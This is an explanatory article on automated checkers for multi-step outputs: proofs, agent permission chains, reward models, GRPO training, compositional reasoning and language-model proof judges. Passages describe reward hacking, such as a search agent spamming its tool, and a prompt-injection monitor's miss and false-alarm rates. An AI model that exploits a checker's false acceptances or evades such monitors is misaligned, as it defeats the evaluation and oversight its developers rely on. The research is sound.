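# Learned and programmatic checkers for chains of conditions in AI training and monitoring

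## What is a chained validity condition, and what can check one?

Developers of AI systems need checkers, which automatically decide whether an output is acceptable. During training, the decision usually takes the form of a reward, a number that makes some outputs more likely in future and others less likely. Once the model is in use, a similar decision determines whether an action goes ahead. A programmatic checker is code that decides validity by fixed rules, while a learned checker is a model trained on examples to decide or score validity.

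Validity is harder to check when it has several parts that depend on each other. An output meets a chained validity condition only if every one of several linked conditions, called links, holds. For example, a proof with one false step leaves the theorem unproved, whereas an essay can still be decent with one weak paragraph.

### Three examples

Proofs are the oldest example of a chained validity condition. To prove that the square of an even number is even, we write the number as 2k, square it to get 4k², rewrite that as 2 × 2k², and conclude that the result is even. Each step must follow from earlier steps, a definition or an established result. If any step does not, the proof does not support the conclusion, even if the conclusion is true.

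Permissions also form chains, because one AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) often hands part of its job to another. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that puts each permission into a digitally signed token. In its banking example, a token lets an agent send money once within 30 seconds. A separate rule lets a supervising agent pass a permission to a worker agent and caps the depth of the chain at three. The worker's payment is valid only if every handover behind it is valid, back to the token that the system itself issued.

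Software packages have a similar history. Someone writes source code, a build service turns it into a package, and users download the package. SLSA, a specification for securing this process, defines provenance as a statement that a particular builder produced the package by running a particular build. SLSA recommends that users or package managers compare the provenance with what they expect for that package. The package passes if it was built from the approved source, they trust the builder, and the downloaded file is the one the builder produced.

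### Links and joint conditions

Suppose the supervisor holds a token for one transfer within 30 seconds, and signs a new token that gives the worker ten transfers within the hour. Both signatures are genuine, but the chain is invalid because the supervisor granted more authority than it had. Nobody can find this fault by inspecting either token alone. The rule that a token can't grant more than the token it derives from is a joint condition, meaning a condition on the relation between links.

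Suresh and Gao write the rule as a comparison. Say the parent token covers action a on resource r, with a budget of b calls, an expiry time e, and room for d further handovers. A child token with the values a′, r′, b′, e′ and d′ must then satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

The ten-transfer token fails both the budget and expiry conditions. *SentinelAgent* (2026), which covers delegation between agents in US federal systems, states the same principle: "No agent can grant more authority than it received."

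*PCM* (2026), which sets out a protocol for messages between agents, includes a small test of whether a valid signature is enough to pass its verifier. The benchmark included 11 permissions that the experimenters deliberately re-signed with the genuine key to imitate a bug in the signing software. The verifier rejected all 11, so it must have checked more than the signature. Racioppi (2026) makes the point in *Mandato*, an unfinished design for signed permissions: "the chain, not the leaf, is the unit of authority". The leaf is the last token, the one the acting agent presents.

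Ordinary reasoning also involves joint conditions. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) asked a language model which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. The model correctly worked out that *Moonstruck*'s director, Norman Jewison, was born in 1926, that *Please Give*'s director, Nicole Holofcener, was born in 1960, and that Jewison was therefore born first, but it then answered *Please Give*. If each step scores 1 when the evidence and earlier steps support it and 0 otherwise, multiplying the scores gives this response a perfect 1 despite its wrong answer.

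There are other cases like this one. Human annotators reviewed 2,598 responses from three models and found 313 whose reasoning pursued the wrong target or did not establish the submitted answer. In 145 of those, every step was sound. Three existing tools that compare claims with evidence caught at most 11% of the 145 when set to flag no more than 5% of good responses.

### Programmatic checkers

An answer matcher compares a model's final answer with a reference answer and reports whether they match. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used one to train a reasoning model on mathematics, and required the model to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where the matcher could find it. Matchers have trouble with correct answers that are written differently from the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180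 minutes".

Unit tests do the equivalent job for code. They run a program on a set of inputs and compare each result with the expected one, giving a pass or a fail for each input. A program that passes has behaved correctly on those inputs, which may be a small sample of the inputs it will receive.

A proof assistant such as Lean takes a theorem and a proof, both written in a formal language, and either accepts the proof or returns an error. Its core code, called the kernel, checks every step in the chain, whereas an answer matcher checks only the final answer.

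Constraint solvers take equations or logical conditions and return solutions or report that none exist. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a problem with two correct answers, 0 and 2, for which a model gave only 2. Substituting 2 back into the problem gave a pass, but this check could not detect the missing 0 because it tested only the answer the model gave. A solver that computed the full solution set found the missing answer.

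A signature validator takes a message, a signature and a public key, and returns valid or invalid. A valid result means someone with the matching private key signed exactly this message. It does not show whether the signer should have signed it, or whether the permission is still in effect. In Suresh and Gao's system, a gateway therefore also checks expiry, revocation, the remaining budget, the identity of the agent presenting the token, and whether the token fits the requested action and resource.

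All of these work from a specification, the exact statement of what the checker has to establish. A checker is sound if it never accepts an output that violates the specification. Soundness does not guarantee that the specification matches what people intended, and any difference between the two is called the specification gap. For example, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, point out that Lean's kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. Soundness depends on a trusted base, the code and assumptions that must be right for the verdict to be right. For a signature, that includes the assumption that nobody has stolen the private key.

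### Learned checkers

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers often train one on pairs of responses, with the better response in each pair labeled. For its helpfulness model, DeepSeek-AI built 66,000 such pairs by having an earlier model compare two responses four times in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear difference. It trained its safety model on 106,000 single responses, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

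A process reward model scores each step of a response, while an ordinary reward model gives one score for the whole response. Process reward models therefore come closest, among learned checkers, to checking a chain link by link, but their scores are estimates and can be wrong.

A language-model judge is a general model instructed to assess something. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the judge receives a prompt, a response and one criterion from a list, and returns 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, with negative weights for unwanted behavior. Judges can also assess single reasoning steps. *SymStep* (2026) criticizes an earlier method in which a model verified its own claims, because errors can slip through and accumulate. It instead uses a sound symbolic checker for each step.

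A monitor is a checker that watches a system's actions during training or use and raises alarms. Either a program or a model can serve as one. Yin built a statistical monitor to catch prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a model reads. It raises an alarm when the statistics of a response differ too much from a learned baseline. The first version looked good in testing but flagged 92% of harmless responses once inputs became realistically varied. Comparing each response only with the baseline for its own prompt cut that to 30%, which is still a lot of false alarms. When the model carried out an injected instruction without leaving a trace in its output, the monitor caught 60% of cases.

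### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker makes a false acceptance when it passes an invalid output, and a false rejection when it fails a valid one. For a monitor, a missed attack is a false acceptance and a false alarm is a false rejection.

Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are valid. Recall is the share of valid outputs that the checker accepts. Huang and colleagues tested three widely used answer matchers for mathematics and found precision above 99% but average recall of only 86%. The counts below are hypothetical and apply those rates to 1,000 answers, half of them valid.

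| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 430 | 70 (false rejections) | 500 |
| Invalid answers | 4 (false acceptances) | 496 | 500 |
| Total | 434 | 566 | 1,000 |

Precision here is 430/434, or about 99%, and recall is 430/500, or 86%. The false acceptance rate is 4/500, or 0.8%, and the false rejection rate is 70/500, or 14%.

Precision depends on the share of answers that are valid as well as on the checker. If the same checker is run on 1,000 answers of which only 50 are valid, it will accept about 43 valid ones and 8 invalid ones, so precision drops to roughly 84%. This matters in training, where a model facing hard problems may get most of them wrong.

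Soundness differs from high precision because a sound checker never makes a false acceptance. Four false acceptances are enough to show that a checker is not sound, but finding none in a sample of 1,000 would not show that it is. A sound checker can also be useless, since one that rejects everything is sound.

### Training against a checker

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that received high rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic correctness check.

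A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy samples a group of answers to one question, and the checker gives each answer a reward r. The algorithm then computes

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage measures how much better an action is than the average in the same situation. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 answers per question. If 4 of the 16 are correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Training then makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones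 less likely, with a limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. If all 16 answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

With this method and simple rules for answers and format, DeepSeek-AI raised a model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The accuracy rule checked only the final result, and no rule checked the reasoning, so a correct answer reached by luck through a broken chain received the same reward as a proper derivation. Gupta and Joshi note that such an answer counts as a false acceptance if the designer wanted valid reasoning. A process reward model can supply rewards for intermediate steps. *DeepSeekMath* calculates the advantage of each token (a word or piece of a word) from the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after that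 token.

The formula contains the checker's reward and no separate term for the truth. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts", which includes false acceptances. A policy is reward hacking when it earns reward by exploiting the checker instead of doing the task. This can happen with programmatic checkers as well as learned ones. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) trained a search agent with a program that computed reward from the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference. When the reward had no further terms for grounding and cost, the agent spammed its search tool and training collapsed.

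### The trade between the two

A program applies an exact rule that someone has to write. According to Verma, the program's score takes almost no compute, is the same every time, and leaves little to exploit when the check matches the goal. Huang and colleagues observe that comprehensive rule sets take time and expertise to write, and that even careful ones miss cases, such as the equivalence of 0.5π and 90° in geometry. Many qualities, such as helpfulness, have no known exact rule.

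A model applies an approximate rule to almost any input. It can recognize that 3 hours is 180 minutes without a conversion table, but it can also be wrong in ways nobody anticipated. In one comparison reported by Gupta and Joshi on a standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Error rates vary between models, and one reward model in the same survey accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

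DeepSeek-AI used rules for mathematics, code and logic, and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. It chose rules for the first group because it had found that learned reward models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training and took substantial resources to retrain.

Checking a single chain can take both a program and a model. In *SentinelAgent*, a program confirms that a worker's permissions are a subset of the supervisor's. To check the vaguer condition that the worker's subtask still serves the original purpose, the system combines keyword rules with a model that classifies whether one text contradicts another. *VeryTrace* (2026) accepts a line of reasoning only if its structure, constraints, steps and conclusion all pass, and it uses a language model to check whether the conclusion follows from the established claims. The subset rule and the conclusion check are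 both joint conditions, but a program handles the first and a model the second because permissions come in a form that code can compare exactly, and reasoning in ordinary language mostly does not.

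## Why is a long chain harder to check than its links?

A checker that works through a chain link by link can make a mistake at every link. Suppose it wrongly flags a good link with probability a, and rejects the whole chain if it flags anything. If its mistakes are independent of each other, a valid chain of n links passes with probability

(1 − a)ⁿ.

With a = 2% and n = 50, that comes to about 36%. So a checker that accepts 98% of good links still rejects almost two thirds of valid 50-link chains.

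To pass 90% of them, a has to be about 0.2%. A developer can lower a by making the checker flag a link only on stronger evidence, but the checker will then miss more broken links. How many more depends on how well it tells good links from broken ones. For example, suppose a checker scores each link, and the scores of good and broken links follow bell curves of equal width with centers three standard deviations apart.

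| Good links wrongly flagged | Broken links missed | Valid 50-link chains accepted | 50-link chains with one broken link accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 36% | 6% |
| 0.2% | 45% | 90% | 41% |

Moving the checker's threshold reduces missed errors at the expense of more false alarms, or the reverse. To reduce both, the checker has to get better at distinguishing links that hold from links that fail.

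### Selection among candidates

Checkers often see many candidates for the same task. A developer might sample 100 proofs and keep any that passes, or an agent might resubmit its work after each rejection. If all the candidates are invalid and the checker accepts each one with probability f, at least one of N gets through with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

For f = 1%, this is 15% with 16 candidates (the number DeepSeek-AI sampled per question) and 63% with 100. To keep it below 5% with 100 candidates, f must be about 0.05% or lower. A false acceptance rate that seems acceptable for single outputs can therefore be far too high for a search.

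### What correlated errors change

Both formulas assume independent mistakes, which is often unrealistic. For example, a judge that misreads some piece of notation will probably misread it throughout a chain. Suppose a checker flags every link in 2% of valid chains and no links in the rest. Its error rate per link is still 2%, but 98% of valid chains pass. If it instead falsely flags exactly one link in every valid 50-link chain, the rate per link is again 2%, but no valid chain passes. The rate per link doesn't determine the acceptance rate for whole chains, so developers need to measure acceptance on whole chains of the length they plan to use.

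Correlation also affects selection. If all the candidates for a problem repeat the same bad argument, the checker will tend to accept all of them or none, so sampling more adds little risk. But correlation also makes rechecking less useful. Two independent checks that each miss 17% of broken links would together miss about 3%, while a judge that misses the same links on both runs would still miss 17%.

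### Can neural networks combine rules they have learned separately?

So far the checker has treated each link separately. A learned checker can also read the whole chain and give one verdict, but it has to consider several links together to catch a violated joint condition. This requires compositional generalization, the ability to handle new or longer combinations of parts that a model learned separately. Most of the evidence comes from models that produce answers rather than judge them, so it applies to checkers to the extent that they have to redo the reasoning to check it.

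In *Faith and Fate*, an influential early study, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem of choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication examples. The fine-tuned model was nearly perfect on problem sizes from its training but failed on larger ones. Training it on solutions with the intermediate steps written out did not fix this.

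Dziri and colleagues compared the steps the models wrote with the correct computation to find where the reasoning went wrong. They called a step a local error if the model computed it wrongly from correct inputs, and a propagation error if the model computed it correctly from wrong inputs. Propagation errors were usually more common, so the models could often do a single step but not a whole sequence. Even among correct final answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, 82.3% had at least one error in the working, which an answer matcher would have missed.

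The same paper has a formula for chains in which each step uses the previous result. Let ε be the chance of an error at a step whose input is right, and let c be the highest chance of getting back to a right value from a wrong one. If sₙ is the probability of being right after n steps, then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁).

As n grows, this bound falls exponentially toward c/(c + ε). With ε = 2% and c = 0.1%, the limit is about 5%. The result depends on recovery being rare, and a model that rereads and corrects its own work may have a much higher c.

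The models in that study are now more than three years old, but small models still do worse on combined questions than on the individual steps. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on 20 two-step questions, such as what the capital of Hamlet's country is. The models answered nearly every individual step correctly, but got only 11 to 14 of the 20 combined questions right, depending on the model and the phrasing. They often gave the answer to the first step instead, such as "Denmark" for the Hamlet question.

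### Solving every milestone but not the problem

In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this gap on harder mathematics and with larger models. They used GPT-5.4 to break each of 354 problems into intermediate goals, or milestones. They then tested six models, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, on each milestone alone and on the full problem. The full problem came with no help, with a list of the milestones, or with the milestones and all their answers. Each model had eight attempts at each test and passed if at least one was correct.

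A problem falls in the composition gap if the model solves every milestone alone but never solves the whole problem, even when it has all the milestone answers. This was the largest category of failure for all six models, accounting for 33–48% of problems. After the team removed cases that a language model had flagged as grading errors, 24–37% remained.

These figures probably overstate how often models fail to combine steps. The team picked problems that an 8B model had failed in eight direct attempts despite solving the milestones, so the set was meant to contain such failures. Some of the milestone lists also left out a step needed to connect the others.

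The team then re-examined 18 problems that human reviewers had labeled as genuine failures of composition in one of the trained models. That model was no longer available, so they gave another 8B model all the milestone answers and graded its responses by hand. It solved 16 of the 18 at least once. Five of the 18 reference answers were defective.

A good part of the measured gap came from the grading, but one clear failure was real. The 8B model solved both milestones in all eight attempts, but when given both answers, it got the full problem wrong all eight times. A 20B model, given the same information, solved it in six of eight attempts.

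### A symbolic grader against a language-model judge

The grader in this study was a program that matched answers by testing for algebraic equality. Wang and colleagues compared its verdicts with an 8B judge's on 400 responses, and later with GPT-5.5's on 997.

| Judge | Responses | Both accept | Both reject | Only the judge accepts | Only the program accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model | 400 | 217 | 124 | 59 | 0 |
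| GPT-5.5 | 997 | 167 | 702 | 127 | 1 |

In almost all the disagreements, the judge accepted an answer that the program rejected. Leniency by the judges explains only some of these cases. One of the researchers examined a sample of GPT-5.5's disagreements with the program without seeing either verdict, and could settle 34 of them. In 18, the answer was correct and the program had failed to parse or match it. In another 6, the reference answer was defective. The judge was wrong in the remaining 10, and in 8 of those it had credited a response that stopped before reaching an answer.

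After adjustment for how the team drew the sample, about two thirds of the disagreements (about 8.7% of all 997 responses) came from the program or the reference answers, and one third (about 4.0%) came from the judge. Nearly all the disagreements were on problems whose answers can take many forms. On competition problems with integer answers, the program and the judge disagreed on only 2 of 299.

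The team found no false acceptances by the program among the 400 responses and put the upper limit on their rate at 0.75%. I would treat this limit with some caution, because the comparison would have missed any wrong answer that both the program and the 8B judge accepted.

### How accuracy falls with depth

Mathematics problems differ in many ways besides the number of steps. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, isolated depth by building artificial worlds of 1,024 states, with actions that move between them. In one world, two actions lead to the same place in either order, like stepping forward then right, or right then forward. They hid some of the moves and tested whether a model could infer them from the others.

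They defined the proof depth of a hidden move as the number of rounds of inference needed to derive it. At depth one, the move follows directly from moves seen in training. At depth two, it also depends on a hidden move of depth one, and so on. A small transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) had these accuracies:

| Proof depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
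| Accuracy | 95% | 49% | 15% | 5% | Chance |

This drop is much steeper than independent errors would predict. Each inference in this world uses three known moves. Even if all three were hidden moves that the model had to infer, and it made each of those inferences and the final one with 95% accuracy, accuracy at depth two would be about 0.95⁴, or 81%, but it was actually 49%.

The decay in accuracy depends heavily on how the network is trained. This model had learned from two-action sequences with the intermediate state hidden from its input. When Detkov and Thomson included the intermediate states in the input, the model failed at every depth. Extending the sequences to three actions raised accuracy at depth two by 43 points and also improved deeper inferences.

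*Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a small transformer trained to learn invented languages from 14 examples each. The model scored 95.2% on the standard benchmark, but its accuracy on new queries fell from 98.4% to 64.5% as inputs grew from two to eight symbols, all within the range it had trained on. With nine symbols, one more than the longest training input, accuracy was 16.3%.

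The model also answered both parts of a two-rule chain correctly but failed on the combination. Willkomm and colleagues say the benchmark score was high because only one of the 200 test languages contained a form of rule absent from training. The rest mostly put new symbols into familiar structures.

### Composition that turned out to be a shortcut

A model can also appear to handle long chains when it doesn't. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to follow chains of relations, such as the spouse of the performer of a song, and to name only the final entity. Models trained on chains of up to 40 steps seemed to do well even on chains of 80.

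The researchers checked this on a 60-step example by replacing the model's internal activations, one position at a time, with activations from a different 60-step example and measuring the effect on the answer. Only the last few relations had much effect. In their data, different starting points could lead to the same entity, so after enough steps the end of the chain nearly determined the answer, and the model had learned to skip the beginning.

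Kohli and colleagues then rebuilt the data so that every relation paired each entity with a different one, which removed the shortcut. Ordinary four-layer transformers could follow only two or three steps. Transformers that run the same layers repeatedly did better. One trained on chains of up to 16 steps could follow 24 when it was allowed more repetitions.

A similar artifact appears in tests that combine functions. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) point out that two different sequences of functions can produce the same output. For example, taking the most common letter of a word gives the same result whether or not you sort the letters first. The accuracy of small models trained only on final outputs fell to near zero on new sequences once the researchers removed those equivalent to training sequences.

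A checker that took a shortcut like this and relied mostly on the last few links could score well on a benchmark and still miss a broken link near the start. Developers can test for this by planting errors at different positions in otherwise valid chains.

### Architecture or accumulated noise?

Researchers disagree about why accuracy falls with length. One explanation is that transformers have built-in limits. In a survey, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, describe three of them:

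- A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces its next token.
- Networks learn smooth functions, whereas exact rules have sharp boundaries. In addition, a change of one digit can trigger a carry that changes every digit after it.
- Each layer can pass only a limited amount of information between positions in the text.

The first limit applies to a single pass through the network. If the model writes out intermediate results, it can read them back, and each written token adds another pass. Yuan and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any Boolean circuit (a network of logic gates) of size T by writing out T steps. Written reasoning therefore removes the limit in principle, though the proof doesn't show that a model will learn the right steps in training or carry them out reliably.

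Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that noise better explains many of these failures. They suggest that a model gives slightly too much attention to irrelevant tokens, and that these small errors accumulate until they cross a threshold and the model writes a wrong token. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, with about 200,000 prompts and written reasoning turned on.

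They found that the formula for independent errors, (1 − r)ⁿ, fit the results poorly. Their own formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which the error can go. When q = 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. The table below uses an invented noise rate of r = 0.0001 and compares this curve with independent errors that give the same accuracy at length 100.

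| Length of task | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated noise | 98% | 63% | 22% |
| Independent errors | 80% | 63% | 40% |

When noise accumulates along a chain, accuracy stays high for a while and then drops quickly. Anyone who tests a judge on short chains and assumes a gentle decline on longer ones could therefore overestimate its accuracy on long chains.

The best evidence for the noise account is that accuracy fell even when the prompt contained the full algorithm and the model only had to carry out the steps, as in a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. When the researchers changed the prompt so that Gemini Flash labeled each digit with its place value, its accuracy improved and it beat the larger Gemini Pro on multiplication.

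However, the formula failed completely for Gemini Pro on ordinary addition, and worked only after the researchers made the model follow a set procedure. A version of the formula in which errors accumulate more slowly fit about as well, so the good fit does not establish the mechanism.

I think the two accounts are largely compatible. The limits on depth concern what a model can do in one pass, while Raju and Netrapalli studied models that write out their reasoning. Their results suggest that written reasoning makes much longer chains possible, but that the risk of error still grows with length.

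Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, tested deployed models on a more practical task, answering 301 questions about patients' health records. Accuracy fell between one-step and four-step questions, from 30.6% to 17.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 37.8% to 14.7% for GPT-4o, and from 37.8% to 23.5% for GPT-5.4. Basu also tested Claude with extended thinking, which did not significantly reduce the decline.

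This is weaker evidence about chains than it seems. The models got most one-step questions wrong, so something other than chain length caused many of the errors. Basu also cut each record to 8,000 characters, and the four-step group included requests for summaries, which are harder to compare with a reference answer.

### When can a model learn to compose from final rewards?

If models don't combine steps reliably, training might teach them to. In RLVR, the reward often depends only on the final answer, so it is not obvious that the model will learn the right steps. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, studied this in a simplified mathematical model. The policy already has a set of skills and has to learn which one to use at each step. For each skill and step, they define the task-advantage ratio as

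(chance of acceptance if the policy uses the skill at that step) / (chance of acceptance if it doesn't).

On average, training makes the skill more likely at that step if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. If the right skill has a clear advantage at every step, the number of training rounds needed grows roughly with the square of the chain's length, so a chain twice as long needs about four times as many rounds.

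This works when each right step improves the chance of a right answer, even if other steps are wrong. It fails for parity problems, where the model must find a hidden subset of bits and report whether the number of ones in it is odd or even. One mistake in the choice of bits makes the answer no better than a coin flip, so a right step helps only if all the others are right too. When the model starts from random choices, the advantage of a right step is 1/2^(d−1) for d bits, or about one in 500,000 for 20 bits, and training time grows exponentially with d.

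Training can also settle on the wrong steps. In one example from the paper, the input is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the policy writes two more digits, each of which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 2. The checker always accepts 1, 1, but it accepts 2, 2 only if the input was 1. If the policy's first digit is 1, the checker accepts with probability p, because the second digit must also be 1. If the first digit is 2, the checker accepts with probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio for writing 1 is the first probability divided by the second, or 2p/(1 − p), which is above 1 only if p is above one third. A policy that starts below one third therefore learns to write 2, 2 and earns the reward half the time, even though the checker makes no mistakes and writing 1, 1 would always earn the reward.

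Barzilai and colleagues assume that skills stay fixed during training, so their results can guide expectations about real models but don't predict how those models will behave. In a small comparison from the milestone study, training an 8B model on final answers raised its score on a set of hard mathematics problems by 20 points, but lowered the share of problems in the composition gap only from 48.3% to 43.8%, before any correction for grading errors.

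### What this implies for a frontier judge

Much of the cleanest evidence comes from small models. Willkomm and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, as did Kohli and colleagues, who caution against extending their results directly to modern language models. The figures for proof depth come from a network with four narrow layers, although Detkov and Thomson also found that training method had large effects in language models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Pruthi and colleagues also used mostly small models, but added a case study with Llama 3-8B.

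I would not use any of these numbers to estimate a frontier judge's error rate. Larger models do much better, and they can write out their reasoning, which most of the small ones could not. How well the larger models judge real proofs has to be tested separately. The small models' results do show that high accuracy on single links doesn't guarantee high accuracy on chains, and that a benchmark can fail to reveal the difference. Accuracy also fell with length in the tests on Gemini and DeepSeek, which are much larger models.

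A judge has one advantage over a model that solves problems, because the chain is already written out. A judge that checks each link separately never needs to compose a long computation, so the main concern is the arithmetic at the start of this section. The evidence on composition also matters if the judge gives one verdict on the whole chain or has to check how the links fit together.

### Why a correct program does not decay

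A program that applies a correct rule to each link has a = 0, so (1 − a)ⁿ is 1 for every n. It also misses no broken links. Suppose the rule for a proof guarantees that a step's conclusion is true whenever its premises are. If the first step starts from true premises and passes, its conclusion is true, so the second step also starts from true premises, and so on to the end. A longer chain takes longer to check, but the program is no more likely to get it wrong. Selection doesn't make it less reliable either, because f is 0 however many candidates there are.

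This holds only if the program can read every link. Someone may first have to translate ordinary language into a form the program accepts. If each valid link has an independent 5% chance of failing because of a translation error, only 36% of valid 20-link chains will pass. The program also needs a rule for each joint condition, such as the limit on what a delegated permission can grant.

If the rule is wrong, the program makes the same mistake every time. One problem in the milestone study asked for a maximum value and the points where it occurs. In all eight attempts, the 8B model put the right maximum in one box and the right points in another. The grader read only the last box and scored the model zero out of eight. More attempts would not have helped, but a programmer could find the faulty rule and fix it for every future answer.

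## How well do language models judge whether a proof is valid?

Most mathematical proofs are written in ordinary language, which programmatic checkers can't reliably parse, so checking one requires a human expert or a language-model judge. Researchers test these judges on fixed sets of proofs already known to be valid or invalid. The proofs' writers had not learned from the judge's verdicts, whereas a policy in training does.

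### Pairs of formal proofs

Formal proofs make a clean test, because Lean settles which ones are valid. For *FormalRewardBench* (2026), Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues assembled 250 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect Lean proof of the same theorem. The theorems come from MiniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems stated in Lean. With the help of Claude Opus 4.5, the team made 50 incorrect proofs of each of these types:

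- a correct proof with one small edit, such as a reference to the wrong hypothesis
- a failed proof from a theorem-proving model, with added comments that defend its reasoning
- Python code in place of the proof steps
- a proof with a mistake typical of theorem-proving models, such as a misapplied lemma
- a long, sophisticated-looking proof that fails.

The benchmark has two scoring rules. Under the single-proof rule, the judge scores each proof separately and must give the correct one a higher score. Under the comparison rule, the judge sees both proofs together, once in each order, and must pick the correct one both times. Claude Opus 4.5 did best under both rules, with 70.1% for single proofs and 59.8% for comparisons.

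Chance is not simply 50% here. A judge that flips a coin for each comparison gets both orders right 25% of the time, and one that always picks the first proof scores 0%. Under the single-proof rule, ties count as wrong. If a judge picks one of k scores at random each time, its chance of scoring the correct proof higher is

(1 − 1/k)/2,

or 25% with two possible scores and 45% with ten. A judge that gives every proof the same score gets 0%. Ties can be common in practice. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Kwok, Li and colleagues report that a standard judge with coarse scores tied on 27% of comparisons between runs of a coding agent.

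Models trained specifically to write Lean proofs were the worst group of judges. The best of them, Gödel-Prover-V2-32B, scored 24.4% on comparisons, about what random guessing would score. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scored 9.4% because it nearly always chose the first proof. It was right 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second. Opus had a milder form of the same bias, scoring 85.0% and 69.7% in the same two cases.

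Ulusan and colleagues suggest that the specialists learned to produce correct proofs but never to spot errors, while models trained as judges had practiced comparing good and bad answers of many kinds. They did not test this explanation. Size alone can't explain the gap, because a judge model with 7 billion parameters and no special training in Lean scored 52.8% on single proofs. DeepSeek-Prover's results also suggest that some specialists failed at comparing proofs, regardless of how well they understood them.

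The table gives comparison scores by type of error. Selene-1-70B is a model trained as a judge.

| Type of incorrect proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Selene-1-70B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit | 46% | 26% | 44% | 16% |
| Misleading comments | 52% | 40% | 44% | 24% |
| Python code | 72% | 38% | 96% | 48% |
| Typical mistake | 50% | 46% | 18% | 20% |
| Long proof | 60% | 36% | 20% | 10% |

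Ulusan and colleagues say typical mistakes and long proofs are the hardest types. Selene's scores fit this, but Opus scored lowest on small edits. With only 50 pairs per type, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so most of the differences between Opus's scores could be chance. According to the paper's text, most frontier models scored 94–100% on the Python pairs, but the three in its table scored 38–72%. Opus's scores in the table average 56%, but its overall score is 59.8%. Since 140 correct pairs would be 56% of 250 or 59.8% of 234, the overall score probably leaves out 16 pairs.

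The paper dates from May 2026 and mostly tests models from 2025. Opus also helped create the incorrect proofs, so it may have found them easier or harder to recognize.

### Grading proofs in ordinary language

Lean can check whether a Lean proof is valid without a language model judge, though a judge might help give partial credit to failed attempts. Judges matter more for informal proofs, which are hard to check in Lean. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *FaithSieve* that a translation into Lean may drop an assumption or reverse an implication. A strong prover may also prove the conclusion in a different way, bypassing the incorrect step in the original proof.

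Language models do well at ordinary proof grading when they have a correct solution to compare with. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, August 2026) tested them on olympiad proofs that experts had graded from 0 to 7, with 6 or more counting as a pass. On a sample of 200 proofs, the open-weight models GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5% and 86.0% of the time, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These differences are too small to rank the models. Failing every proof would have matched the human decision 71.5% of the time, because most of the proofs had failing grades.

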